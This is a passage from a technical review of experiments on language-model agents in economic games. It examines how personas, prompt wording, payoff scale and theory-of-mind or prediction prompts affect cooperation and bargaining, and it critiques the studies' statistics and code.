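Here $p_{XY}$ is the probability of cooperating after the agent played $X$ and its partner played $Y$, where $C$ is cooperation and $D$ is defection. Tit-for-tat scores 0 on persistence. Persistence was higher than reciprocity in all five models, narrowly in Claude (0.29 and 0.24) and by a wide margin in Qwen (0.75 and −0.10). These figures seem to combine agents with different personas, which could inflate persistence. If agents with one persona always choose B and agents with the other always choose A,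 an agent's last move predicts its next one even if the agent ignores its own record.

### Possible explanations

In a police interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the interrogator by betraying the other suspect. Han and colleagues consider this ambiguity the most likely reason for the inversion in Qwen and Grok, but they didn't test it. The story was the same at every scale, so the ambiguity could also explain the results for Claude and Gemini 3.5 only if those models' interpretation of "cooperative" changed somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25.

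A model might also treat the penalties as rewards. The matrix would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but A would become the cooperative choice and B the selfish one. Choosing B would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chose B, yet both players would earn more by both choosing A (6 each) than by both choosing B (2 each). A selfish agent would therefore choose B, which the experimenters would record as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would choose A, which they would record as defection.

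This mistake is easy to make. In an earlier study of the same game, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) list 10 as the temptation to defect and 6 as the reward for mutual cooperation, which is correct only if the numbers are gains. They also suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising penalties in Vietnamese at a multiplier of 0.1, but their evidence is weak because ordinary mutual defection also produces high penalties.

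The two explanations predict the same choices, but researchers could test them separately. If the effect returned to normal when a neutral story replaced the interrogation but the penalties stayed, the story would be the likely cause. If it returned to normal when the interrogation stayed but the prompt expressed the outcomes as gains, confusion about penalties would be the likely cause. A simpler check is to ask the model which option is better for the other player.

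Huynh and colleagues also ran a three-player public goods game, in which the personas had their usual effect. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time with a selfish persona, and more often with a cooperative one. The options were "Contribute" and "Keep", and contributions produced gains for the group. This game had neither the interrogator nor the penalties, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. The models were also older than those of Han and colleagues.

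Han and colleagues list four broader explanations for the effects of scale and ran a small check on only one. The first is that the persona and story, which stay the same as the numbers change, may have more influence when the numbers are small. This fits Qwen fairly well if Qwen associates "cooperative" with Option A, because its inverted effect shrank from about 90 points at the smallest scales to 57 at the largest. It doesn't fit Claude, whose effect was about 21 points at both 0.25 and 1,000, despite a 4,000-fold increase in the penalties. A stronger influence from the same text also can't explain a change of sign, unless the model interprets the text differently.

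The second explanation is that models process small decimals differently from whole numbers. In the small check, Han and colleagues wrote the penalties for Gemini 3.5 with three decimal places instead of two. Cooperation changed by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points when the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 1. But the check covered average cooperation, which can stay steady while the persona effect reverses. Still, decimals alone are unlikely to cause the reversal, because the persona effect in Claude and Gemini 3.5 already had its normal direction at a multiplier of 0.25, where the penalties are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

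The third possibility is that developers differ in how they train their models to follow instructions. Comparing an open model before and after this training would test that explanation. The fourth possibility is that models learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. In human experiments, higher stakes usually have modest effects, mostly when the sums are large compared with people's income. In the models, much of the change occurred at or below the original scale, and average cooperation in Grok ranged from 27 to 91 per cent. Han and colleagues suggest describing each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome", to see how much of the effect depends on numbers.

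### Languages and faulty translations

The effect of scale also varied with language. In English, Grok cooperated 14 per cent of the time at the smallest scale and 100 per cent at the largest. Claude's cooperation rose from 35 to 46 per cent in English but fell from 65 to 40 per cent in French. Averaging over languages or models therefore hides much of the change.

Differences between languages may partly reflect errors in the prompts. Han and colleagues report that the Arabic and Chinese versions describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. They took these prompts from FAIRGAME, an existing test framework, and kept the error to match the published version. They therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and don't attribute differences between them to language or culture.

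The English and French prompts don't contain the error, so it can't explain the effects of scale in those languages. It could still have contributed to the persona inversion, since it makes the confusion between penalties and rewards more likely. Han and colleagues' persona table combines all five languages, so it doesn't show whether the inversion was stronger in Arabic and Chinese. They have released the data from every game, so others could check.

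### The same persona in three formats

Han and colleagues changed the numbers but kept the English persona lines the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment that kept the numbers fixed and gave agents the same persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour.

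The agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, and each condition had 30 runs. Other conditions changed the description of the game or the format of the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when agents played copies of themselves. The figures come from the October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which corrects for the number of comparisons. An asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

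| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game wording | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23 per cent with the list. A researcher who used only the paragraph might have concluded that strategic agents learn to cooperate, while the list alone might have suggested the opposite. For DeepSeek, the May paper gives a difference of only about 1 point, probably because it compares just the paragraph and the list.

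However, the three versions don't say exactly the same thing. The paragraph tells the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The list turns this phrase into a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", and drops the words "You are". The added emphasis may have made agents more competitive, regardless of layout. Putting the paragraph's sentences into bullets without changing a word would isolate the effect of layout.

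The results also depended on the opponent. Against four fixed strategies, the choice between paragraph and list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third as much as when it played a copy of itself. Three of the four strategies ignore the agent's moves, whereas two copies can respond to each other's defections. The effect was also larger for Claude and Gemini when they played copies of themselves, but smaller for DeepSeek.

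Even the ranking of the formats changed for GPT-5.2. Agents given the table cooperated least against all four fixed strategies. Against an opponent that always cooperates, they earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given the paragraph. Defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so agents given the table must have defected in almost every round and agents given the paragraph in almost none. When GPT-5.2 played copies of itself, however, agents given the list cooperated no more than agents given the table.

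The descriptions of the game weren't entirely neutral either. In one, the options were "Cooperate fairly" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain", and GPT-5.2 cooperated more with this wording. In another, cooperation was "safer but vulnerable" and defection was "riskier". These labels are misleading in a single round, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point while cooperating can earn 0.

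Changing the record of past rounds from a table to sentences, or adding summary statistics, usually made less difference. The 13.8-point difference in Gemini wasn't significant, but with only 30 runs per condition, the result is weak evidence that memory format doesn't matter.

### What a study with one wording needs

More runs can't make up for testing only one wording. Suppose that researchers try $w$ wordings of a persona, with $n$ runs of each. If the persona's effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ between wordings and $\sigma_r$ between runs, the standard error of the average effect is

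$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{w}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{wn}}.$$

For example, suppose $\sigma_w$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma_r$ is 40. The standard error is 20 points for a single wording with 10,000 runs, but about 9 points for five wordings with 100 runs each. The usual calculation leaves out $\sigma_w$, so it would give only 0.4 points for the single wording.

A study that uses one wording can therefore support a claim about that prompt in that model, but not about cooperative or selfish agents in general. For a broader claim, researchers need several formats and several wordings, including one that says whom the agent should cooperate with. They also need an agent without a persona and at least two payoff scales, one with all payoffs below 1. They should report each model separately and decide before the experiment how large a change would overturn their conclusion.

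Phelps and Russell came closer to this than most by varying both their persona descriptions and the labels in the game. Such checks can be cheap. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including pilots and failed runs.

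## Assigned motives and levels of theory of mind in ultimatum bargaining

Most experiments so far vary either the persona or the theory-of-mind instruction, or add them in a fixed order. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests every combination of the two in an ultimatum game. Every agent had a greedy, fair or selfless motive, and the motive had much larger effects than the instructions to think about the other player. A revised version from October 2026 corrects one of the main findings, but its figures also raise doubts about part of the analysis that Yadav and colleagues left unchanged.

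The prompt defines a greedy person as one who "only cares about themselves", a fair person as one willing to share equally, and a selfless person as one "willing to give everything to others". It then assigns the agent one of these three types.

In the first of five reasoning conditions, agents decide straight away. In the second, they think step by step. In the other three, they are prompted to consider beliefs, desires and intentions: their own (zero-order), the other player's (first-order), or both. Zero-order reasoning is introspection, since it involves no other mind. None of the prompts includes second-order reasoning, in which the agent would consider what the other player thinks about it.

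Three motives in each role make nine pairings. Ten games for each combination of pairing, reasoning condition and model made 2,700 games in total. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

### Rejection as punishment and as bargaining

In a single-round ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer is costly punishment by the injured party. Yadav and colleagues, however, let the game go on after a rejection. The proposer makes a new offer, and both players get nothing only if the fifth round ends without a deal. Suppose a responder turns down $x$ dollars, expects a later deal with probability $p$, and expects to get $y$ dollars from it. Rejecting pays if

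$$py > x.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $y = 4$, turning down 2 dollars yields 3.60 dollars on average. A greedy responder therefore has a selfish reason to reject low offers, and only a rejection in the fifth round is sure to lose money. The printed prompts mention a maximum number of rounds without giving the number, so agents may have had no way to identify the last round. Yadav and colleagues score every rejection as punishment, but most rejections in this game are probably attempts to get a better offer.

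### The deviation score

To measure how well agents followed their motives, Yadav and colleagues set an expected share for each motive, shown in the table in dollars out of 10.

| Motive | Share a proposer first asks for | Share a responder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7 or more | 6 or more |
| Fair | 5 | 5 |
| Selfless | 3 or less | 4 or less |

If $N$ is the set of expected shares and $x$ is the agent's actual share, the deviation score is the distance to the nearest expected value:

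$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \min_{n \in N} |x - n|.$$

A greedy proposer that asks for 6 dollars scores 1, and one that asks for 8 scores 0. A selfless proposer that asks for 8 scores 5.

For rejections, $x$ is the share that the responder turned down, and a higher score counts as better because it means the offer was further from the norm. This works for a fair responder that rejects an offer of 0 dollars and scores 5. But a fair responder also scores 5 for rejecting an offer of all 10 dollars. GPT-4o mini did this when playing against a selfless proposer, and it's hard to see that rejection as punishment of unfair treatment.

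### What the reasoning conditions changed

The table shows regression coefficients, which are roughly differences in dollars. Coefficients for the reasoning conditions are relative to chain of thought, and those for the motives are relative to a fair motive. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher in the third. An asterisk marks coefficients that weren't statistically significant.

| | Opening proposals | Accepted offers | Rejected offers |
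|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.140 | 0.258 | −0.387 |
| About oneself | −0.120 | −0.172* | 0.047* |
| About the other | −0.164 | −0.031* | −0.143* |
| About both | −0.139 | −0.253 | −0.208 |
| Greedy proposer | 0.623 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Selfless proposer | 0.581 | 1.360 | 1.640 |
| Greedy responder | −0.026* | 0.041* | −0.397 |
| Selfless responder | 0.020* | 0.743 | −1.435 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that proposers benefit most from reasoning about the other player, but that condition beat no reasoning by only 2.4 cents (0.164 against 0.140). All four alternatives did slightly better than chain of thought, so the main result is that step-by-step reasoning made opening proposals a little worse.

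Responders that accepted an offer came closest to the norm when they reasoned about both players. They were 51 cents closer than responders that didn't reason, but chain of thought alone accounts for half of that gain. Responders that answered questions only about the other player's mind (first-order reasoning) came just 3 cents closer than those using chain of thought alone. This may be because they often analysed the proposer and never mentioned their own motive, a pattern the researchers noticed in a sample of the reasoning texts.

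Rejections showed no benefit over chain of thought. Reasoning about both players made them significantly worse.

Even these small effects are uncertain. The 2,700 games consist of 270 combinations of model, reasoning condition and motives, with ten games each. Because games within a combination aren't independent, Yadav and colleagues refitted the regressions with a mixed-effects model, which gives each combination $i$ its own random shift $u_i$:

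$$\mathrm{DS}_{ij} = \beta^{\top} x_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ describes the combination and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation in game $j$. Eight of the nine significant motive effects stayed significant. Only one of the eight significant reasoning effects stayed significant, the effect for proposers who reasoned about the other player, and only at the 5 per cent level. The table has twelve reasoning coefficients, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance.

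A smaller follow-up with four newer models suggests that the effect of reasoning may also vary, although the regressions assume that each reasoning condition has the same effect in every model and for every motive. Without reasoning, selfless proposers using Gemini 2.5 Pro had average opening scores of 0 to 0.3, depending on the responder's motive. When they reasoned about both players, the scores rose to between 1.1 and 1.9. With GPT-5.4 nano, they fell from between 1.4 and 3.5 to 0. There were only ten games per condition, but the average effect across models like these could be near zero even if reasoning strongly affected each one.

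### What the motive effects measure

The motive coefficients are much larger than the reasoning coefficients, but they measure how much further greedy or selfless agents were from their own norm than fair agents were from theirs, not how much a motive changed the offers. The fair norm is also easy to meet, because an even split is an obvious choice.

The score for accepted offers depends on both players. If a selfless proposer offers everything and a fair responder accepts, the responder scores 5. This may be why selfless proposers have such a large coefficient in the second column.

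The greedy coefficient for opening proposals, 0.623, conflicts with Yadav and colleagues' corrected analysis of strategies. That analysis, which scores any share within the expected range as zero, implies that greedy agents' openings were on average less than 10 cents from the norm, so they can't have been 62 cents worse than fair agents' openings. The most likely explanation is that the regressions, which use separate code, penalise greedy proposers for asking for more than 7 dollars.

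A robustness check supports the same conclusion. Yadav and colleagues widened the fair norm for proposers from 5 dollars to a range of 3 to 7, and the greedy coefficient changed from 0.62 to −1.20. Since the greedy norm stayed the same, fair proposers' average score must have risen by about 1.8, although a wider range should only lower it. The code may have measured the distance to the nearest end of the range even for shares inside it, which would put a 5-dollar share 2 dollars from the norm.

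### The corrected strategy result

Agents also chose a label for each move, such as "propose greedily" or "propose fairly". The original paper reported that greedy proposers came closer to the norm when their strategy contradicted their motive. This result came from an error in the code. No greedy agent had labelled an opening proposal as generous, and the analysis gave this empty category an average deviation of zero, which counted as a perfect fit to the norm.

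In the corrected analysis, greedy agents chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening proposals, fair agents chose a fair one for 848 of 900, and selfless agents chose a generous one for 740 of 899. Strategies that matched the motive also came closer to the norm in nearly every comparison. Yadav and colleagues conclude that agents choose the right strategy but carry it out too mildly. Their evidence is that greedy proposers ended up with an average of 60 to 64 per cent of the money, below the norm of 70.

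The strategy labels are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem, because the required format makes the model write its offer before it picks a label.

The 60 to 64 per cent share is also not directly comparable with the 70 per cent norm, because the norm applies to the opening proposal and the share was measured after bargaining. Greedy agents did open greedily. Selfless agents' opening proposals were not generous enough. In the proposals they labelled "generous", they kept about 4 dollars on average, a dollar more than the norm allows.

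### How greedy agents lose ground

In the follow-up with newer models, all greedy proposers opened within the greedy range, but the final split depended heavily on the responder. The table gives the proposer's average percentage share in games that ended in a deal. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two conditions tested, reasoning by neither player and reasoning by both.

| Greedy proposer | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
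|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 50 | 89–90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50–51 | 49–50 | 55–85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47–48 | 58–80 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56–74 | 66–83 | 67–78 |

Claude's games against fair responders all lasted five rounds and ended in an even split. The rejected offers averaged 2.50 dollars, which would fit offers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars before a final offer of 5. Against selfless responders, the same model kept about 90 per cent in the first round. It could therefore act on a greedy motive, and it raised its offers only when the responder kept refusing.

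Concessions like these can be purely selfish, since 5 dollars is better than nothing. A greedy agent that never conceded would fit its persona more closely but might earn less. To test whether greedy proposers are mild or concede to get a deal, an experimenter could pair them with a programmed responder that accepts every offer and with another that rejects the first four.

### Cooperative fine-tuning as an explanation

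Yadav and colleagues suggest that agents hold back because developers train language models to be cooperative. This training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it rewards the answers that people prefer. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any models from before this training. They cite the stability of GPT-4o's results under reworded prompts as confirmation, but this shows only that the results don't depend on one wording, not which stage of training produced them.

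In the opening proposals, generosity is restrained more than greed, the opposite of what cooperative training should produce. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which tells every proposer, including the selfless ones, "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." In one printed game, a selfless agent using Llama 3.1 8B tries to reconcile this goal with its motive, settles on an even split in its reasoning, and then proposes to keep 8 dollars. Removing that sentence from the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

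A general pull towards equal splits could explain both shortfalls, but Yadav and colleagues could not measure it because they gave every agent a motive. Other experiments suggest that models differ in their default offers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), some models offered more than half of the money, while others came close to the selfish benchmark. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu reports a replication with five consumer chatbots, which made offers between 30 and 47 per cent.

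Selfish personas can also change offers greatly. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models descriptions at five levels of selfishness. In a single-round game, proposers chose between splitting 40 euros equally and keeping 32. The share of equal splits fell from 91 per cent at the lowest level to 17 per cent at the highest, a steeper drop than among people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always chose the equal split at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. A game with only two options can't show whether a model's offers are slightly too generous for its persona, but these results make it unlikely that fine-tuning prevents selfish offers in general.

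Responders in the same experiment followed their personas much less. They were offered a fixed 8 euros, which they lost if they rejected the offer. Acceptance rose from 69 per cent at the lowest level of selfishness to 92 per cent at the middle level, then fell to 75 per cent at the highest. Five models accepted every time. The written justifications changed far more than the decisions, and the share containing the word "fairness" fell from 89 to 9 per cent.

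Some evidence from outside these games supports the fine-tuning explanation. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had chat models play 800 fictional characters and used language models to score the performances. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) reports that the later, preference-based stage of training substantially widened the gap between moral and immoral characters. Both studies concern dialogue rather than decisions about money, and neither explains why selfless agents would hold back.

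*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models from before and after fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues lacked this comparison, but the task here was different: predicting human decisions. In repeated bargaining games, the earlier version predicted better in 75 of 79 valid pairs, and telling the models to be selfish didn't close the gap. The later version did better in single-round games and in the first round of longer ones. Fine-tuning therefore changes how models represent bargaining once it is under way, which is also when greedy agents lost ground. But a model that predicts people poorly isn't necessarily a mild bargainer, so the explanation still needs a test in which both versions play.

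### Norms set by hand

Yadav and colleagues based the norms in the deviation score on earlier research, not on data from people who played this game. Because experimenters have rarely studied selfless behaviour, they defined it as the opposite of greedy behaviour. A low score therefore means that an agent followed its instructions as the researchers understood them, not that it behaved as a person would.

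The two can even conflict. Greedy agents that ended up with 60 to 64 per cent were close to the roughly 60 per cent that student proposers initially ask for. An agent that made a typical student's opening demand would miss all three norms for proposers.

The 70 per cent threshold for greedy openings has some support. Ferraz and colleagues compared their agents with people whose selfishness they had measured with a questionnaire. In the most selfish group, 34 per cent of proposers chose the equal split and the rest kept 80 per cent, so proposers kept about 70 per cent on average. The responder norms lack such support because Ferraz and colleagues describe the human results inconsistently. They write in the introduction that selfish people accept unfair offers more often, but report in the results that acceptance falls steeply as selfishness rises.

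## Predicting the other player's move before choosing

Most theory-of-mind instructions contain open questions about the partner's character, beliefs or motives. In a narrower method, the model predicts only the partner's next move, then chooses its own with the prediction in its context. Experimenters can check the prediction as soon as the partner moves. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) call this method social chain-of-thought prompting in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They tested it on GPT-4, first in a 2023 preprint of the same title and later with human partners.

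### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If they choose different events, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed a partner that alternates between football and ballet.

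GPT-4 played ten rounds as the first player and chose football every time, so it coordinated with its partner in only half the rounds. Changing the option labels, the currency or the cover story made no difference. But when asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 was correct from round 5 onwards. It was correct from round 3 onwards when the prompt described the same game as one between two other players.

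When GPT-4 had to predict the other player's move before choosing, it began to alternate in round 5. The preprint says round 6, perhaps because the partner chose football in round 5, so alternating and sticking with football look the same in that round. The table shows the first six rounds and the total for all ten, assuming that GPT-4 chose football in the first four rounds in both cases.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
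|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | football | ballet | football | ballet | football | ballet | |
| GPT-4, no prediction | football | football | football | football | football | football | |
| Points | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4, prediction first | football | football | football | football | football | ballet | |
| Points | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 71 |

The partner's total rises from 35 to 65. GPT-4 also started to coordinate at about the point its predictions became correct, which suggests that its predictions influenced its choices.

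Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 answer with a single token, roughly one word, so without the prediction step it had no room to reason in writing. Ordinary chain of thought might have helped as much. The game also makes it unusually easy to choose a move after predicting the other player's, because the best reply is the same move. A model that repeated its prediction would coordinate without comparing any payoffs.

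Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of this game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prediction step significantly increased both coordination and the human players' scores. People were also more likely to believe they had played against another person. The estimate for that last effect is 0.54, which lies outside the paper's confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42. The interval is probably a copying error, because the same one appears with the result for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

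### Why a correct prediction can reduce cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma used by Akata and colleagues, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. One programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, earning 90 points. When the prompt described the partner's strategy in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds and earned 95.

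Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had the opposite effect, and the model resumed cooperating in round 3. This information provides an innocent explanation for the other player's previous move, though it is little help in predicting the next one.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a formal account of why prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. Let $q(b)$ be the probability that an agent assigns to its partner's next move being $b$, and let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff if it plays $a$ and its partner plays $b$. Kang represents social chain of thought as two steps:

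$$\hat b = \arg\max_b\, q(b), \qquad a = \arg\max_a\, u(a,\hat b).$$

In social chain of thought, the agent predicts its partner's most likely move, $\hat b$, and makes the best reply to it. Kang compares this with a more general rule, posterior-sampling best response. Under that rule, the agent draws a complete strategy for its partner, such as "alternates" or "always chooses football", at random from its beliefs. It then follows the plan that does best against that strategy over future rounds. Social chain of thought is similar but simpler, because the agent looks only one round ahead and treats its best guess as certain.

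Treating a guess as certain can lower a player's score. Suppose the first player in the Battle of the Sexes thinks the partner will choose ballet with probability $q$. Choosing ballet earns $7q$ points on average and choosing football earns $10(1-q)$, so ballet is better only if $q$ is above 10/17, or about 59 per cent. At 55 per cent, a model using social chain of thought still chooses ballet, although football would earn 4.5 points on average and ballet 3.85.

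In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply whether the other player cooperates or defects, so an agent that predicts perfectly and chooses the best reply always defects.

Kang proves a related result for repeated games. The proof assumes that the game never ends, that everyone knows their own payoffs and sees all past moves, and that every player uses social chain of thought with a fixed way of breaking ties. Players must also start with beliefs that don't rule out what the others actually do, and update them by Bayes' rule. The framework also excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, in which two players can't both predict correctly and reply optimally.

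Under these assumptions, play eventually settles into a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Every player follows a fixed rule, so there is always one definite next move to predict. As beliefs become accurate, each player predicts the others' moves correctly and makes the best reply to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players choose the same event as each other in every round, though they may alternate between the two events. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes, so it is little help in predicting a ten-round game.

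To cooperate for selfish reasons, an agent must predict how its partner will respond to its own move. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever, and that the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Always cooperating earns $8/(1-\delta)$ on average, while defecting from now on earns $10 + 5\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good if

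$$8 \geq 10(1-\delta) + 5\delta,$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.4. The prediction for the next round is the same in both calculations: the partner will cooperate. Only the longer forecast gives a selfish agent a reason to do so too. The public goods question from Cross and colleagues, about the group's reaction, comes closer to asking for this longer forecast.

Kang reports that simulations confirmed the difference between one-step prediction and planning. Copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma. One-step prediction was often enough to reach some single-round equilibrium, but cooperation that depended on future rounds generally required the planning rule. However, the planning agents had considerable help. They guessed their partner's strategy from a short list, and a program then simulated the game to find the best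 plan. The results support the theory about the two rules, but they don't show that a prompt alone would make Qwen plan this way.

The human experiment fits the theory less well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction step slightly increased mutual cooperation between people and GPT-4, but people's scores didn't change significantly. Mutual cooperation requires both players to cooperate, so GPT-4 can't always have made the best one-round reply, which is to defect. It may have cooperated when it predicted cooperation, just as it matched its partner's choices in the Battle of the Sexes. People may also have cooperated more in response to GPT-4's behaviour, and the measure of mutual cooperation doesn't show which player changed first.

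### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Kang's account assumes that an agent acts on its prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this assumption and introduced two terms for the abilities involved. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the second by regret, which is the number of points an agent loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner:

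$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is what the agent earns in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best strategy would earn.

The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best play would have, about the same shortfall as choosing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, the shortfall would have been only 0.05.

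Riemer and colleagues then tried several prompts, including the prediction step from Akata and colleagues. The table shows the points that Llama 3 70B lost per round against partners that always made the same move. The first row instead shows a simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs. The prompt in the fifth row stated what the partner was about to do, and the prompt in the last row also stressed earning as much as possible.

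| | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Direct answer | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Prediction first | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Partner's actual move given | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| The same, with emphasis on earnings | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Predicting first helped Llama 3 in two of the games but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where it had worked for GPT-4. Even when the prompt included the partner's actual move, Llama 3 did worse than the simple program in every game. So its main problem was choosing a reply, which a better prediction can't fix.

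Another open model, Mixtral 8x7B, had the same difficulty. In one version of the prediction step, it correctly predicted 97 per cent of its partner's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but lost 2.1 points per round. Choosing the move it predicted each time would have reduced the loss to about 0.2. Ordinary chain of thought did about as well as predicting first, or better, in all three games. The GPT-4 experiment did not include this comparison, and the Mixtral result suggests that some of the benefit in that experiment could have come from any written reasoning.

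If the aim is cooperation, a lower loss in the prisoner's dilemma column is not an improvement. These partners ignored what the agent did, so the best play was always to defect, and every point lost came from cooperating. The prediction step reduced Llama 3's losses from 1.00 to 0.55, so it must have made the model cooperate less with at least one of the partners. An agent can therefore score well on this measure of functional theory of mind by exploiting a partner who always cooperates.

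Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Against partners that always made the same move in rock-paper-scissors, it lost only 0.07 points per round, slightly less than the simple program. Yet when asked to predict its partner's move, it was right 64 per cent of the time. Asking a reasoning model for a prediction may therefore be a poor test of how well it adapts.

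Against a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, the same model predicted 89 per cent of moves correctly but lost 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.12 against the unresponsive partners. Mutual defection can make a partner's moves easy to predict, and the model may have defected in almost every round. Tit-for-tat would then have defected too, and the model would never have discovered that its partner was willing to cooperate.

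### Opponent modelling in newer models

The models that Riemer and colleagues tested are now old, and some newer ones are much better at using what they know about an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared several models with people in two competitive games. In the first, an inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and the human subjects played the employee for 150 rounds against an employer program that learned from their choices and anticipated their reactions.

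The table gives average payoffs. People averaged about 27.3. GPT-5, which Sohail and colleagues tested only without the prediction step, averaged 26.6.

| | Direct answer | Prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent, which is plausible for GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, and both models still improved. A simpler explanation is that the prediction step made the models less repetitive. Without it, GPT-4.1 worked in 5 per cent of rounds and DeepSeek in 1 per cent, so a program that tracked their choices could easily learn to inspect. With it, they worked in 47 and 40 per cent of rounds, and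 even a random mixture of working and shirking would have been harder to exploit.

According to a caption, the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice", which doesn't specify whether the model or the program made the selection. If the program did, the experiment shows that a model can produce a prediction, but not that it can act on one.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs with three levels of reasoning. A level-0 program did not reason about its opponent, a level-1 program expected a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 program expected a level-1 opponent. The best reply is to reason one level deeper than the program. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level and did slightly better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The prediction step didn't significantly change DeepSeek's average payoff, but it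 made DeepSeek's performance decline less steeply as the opponent's level rose. Any gains against the more sophisticated programs therefore came with losses against the simplest one.

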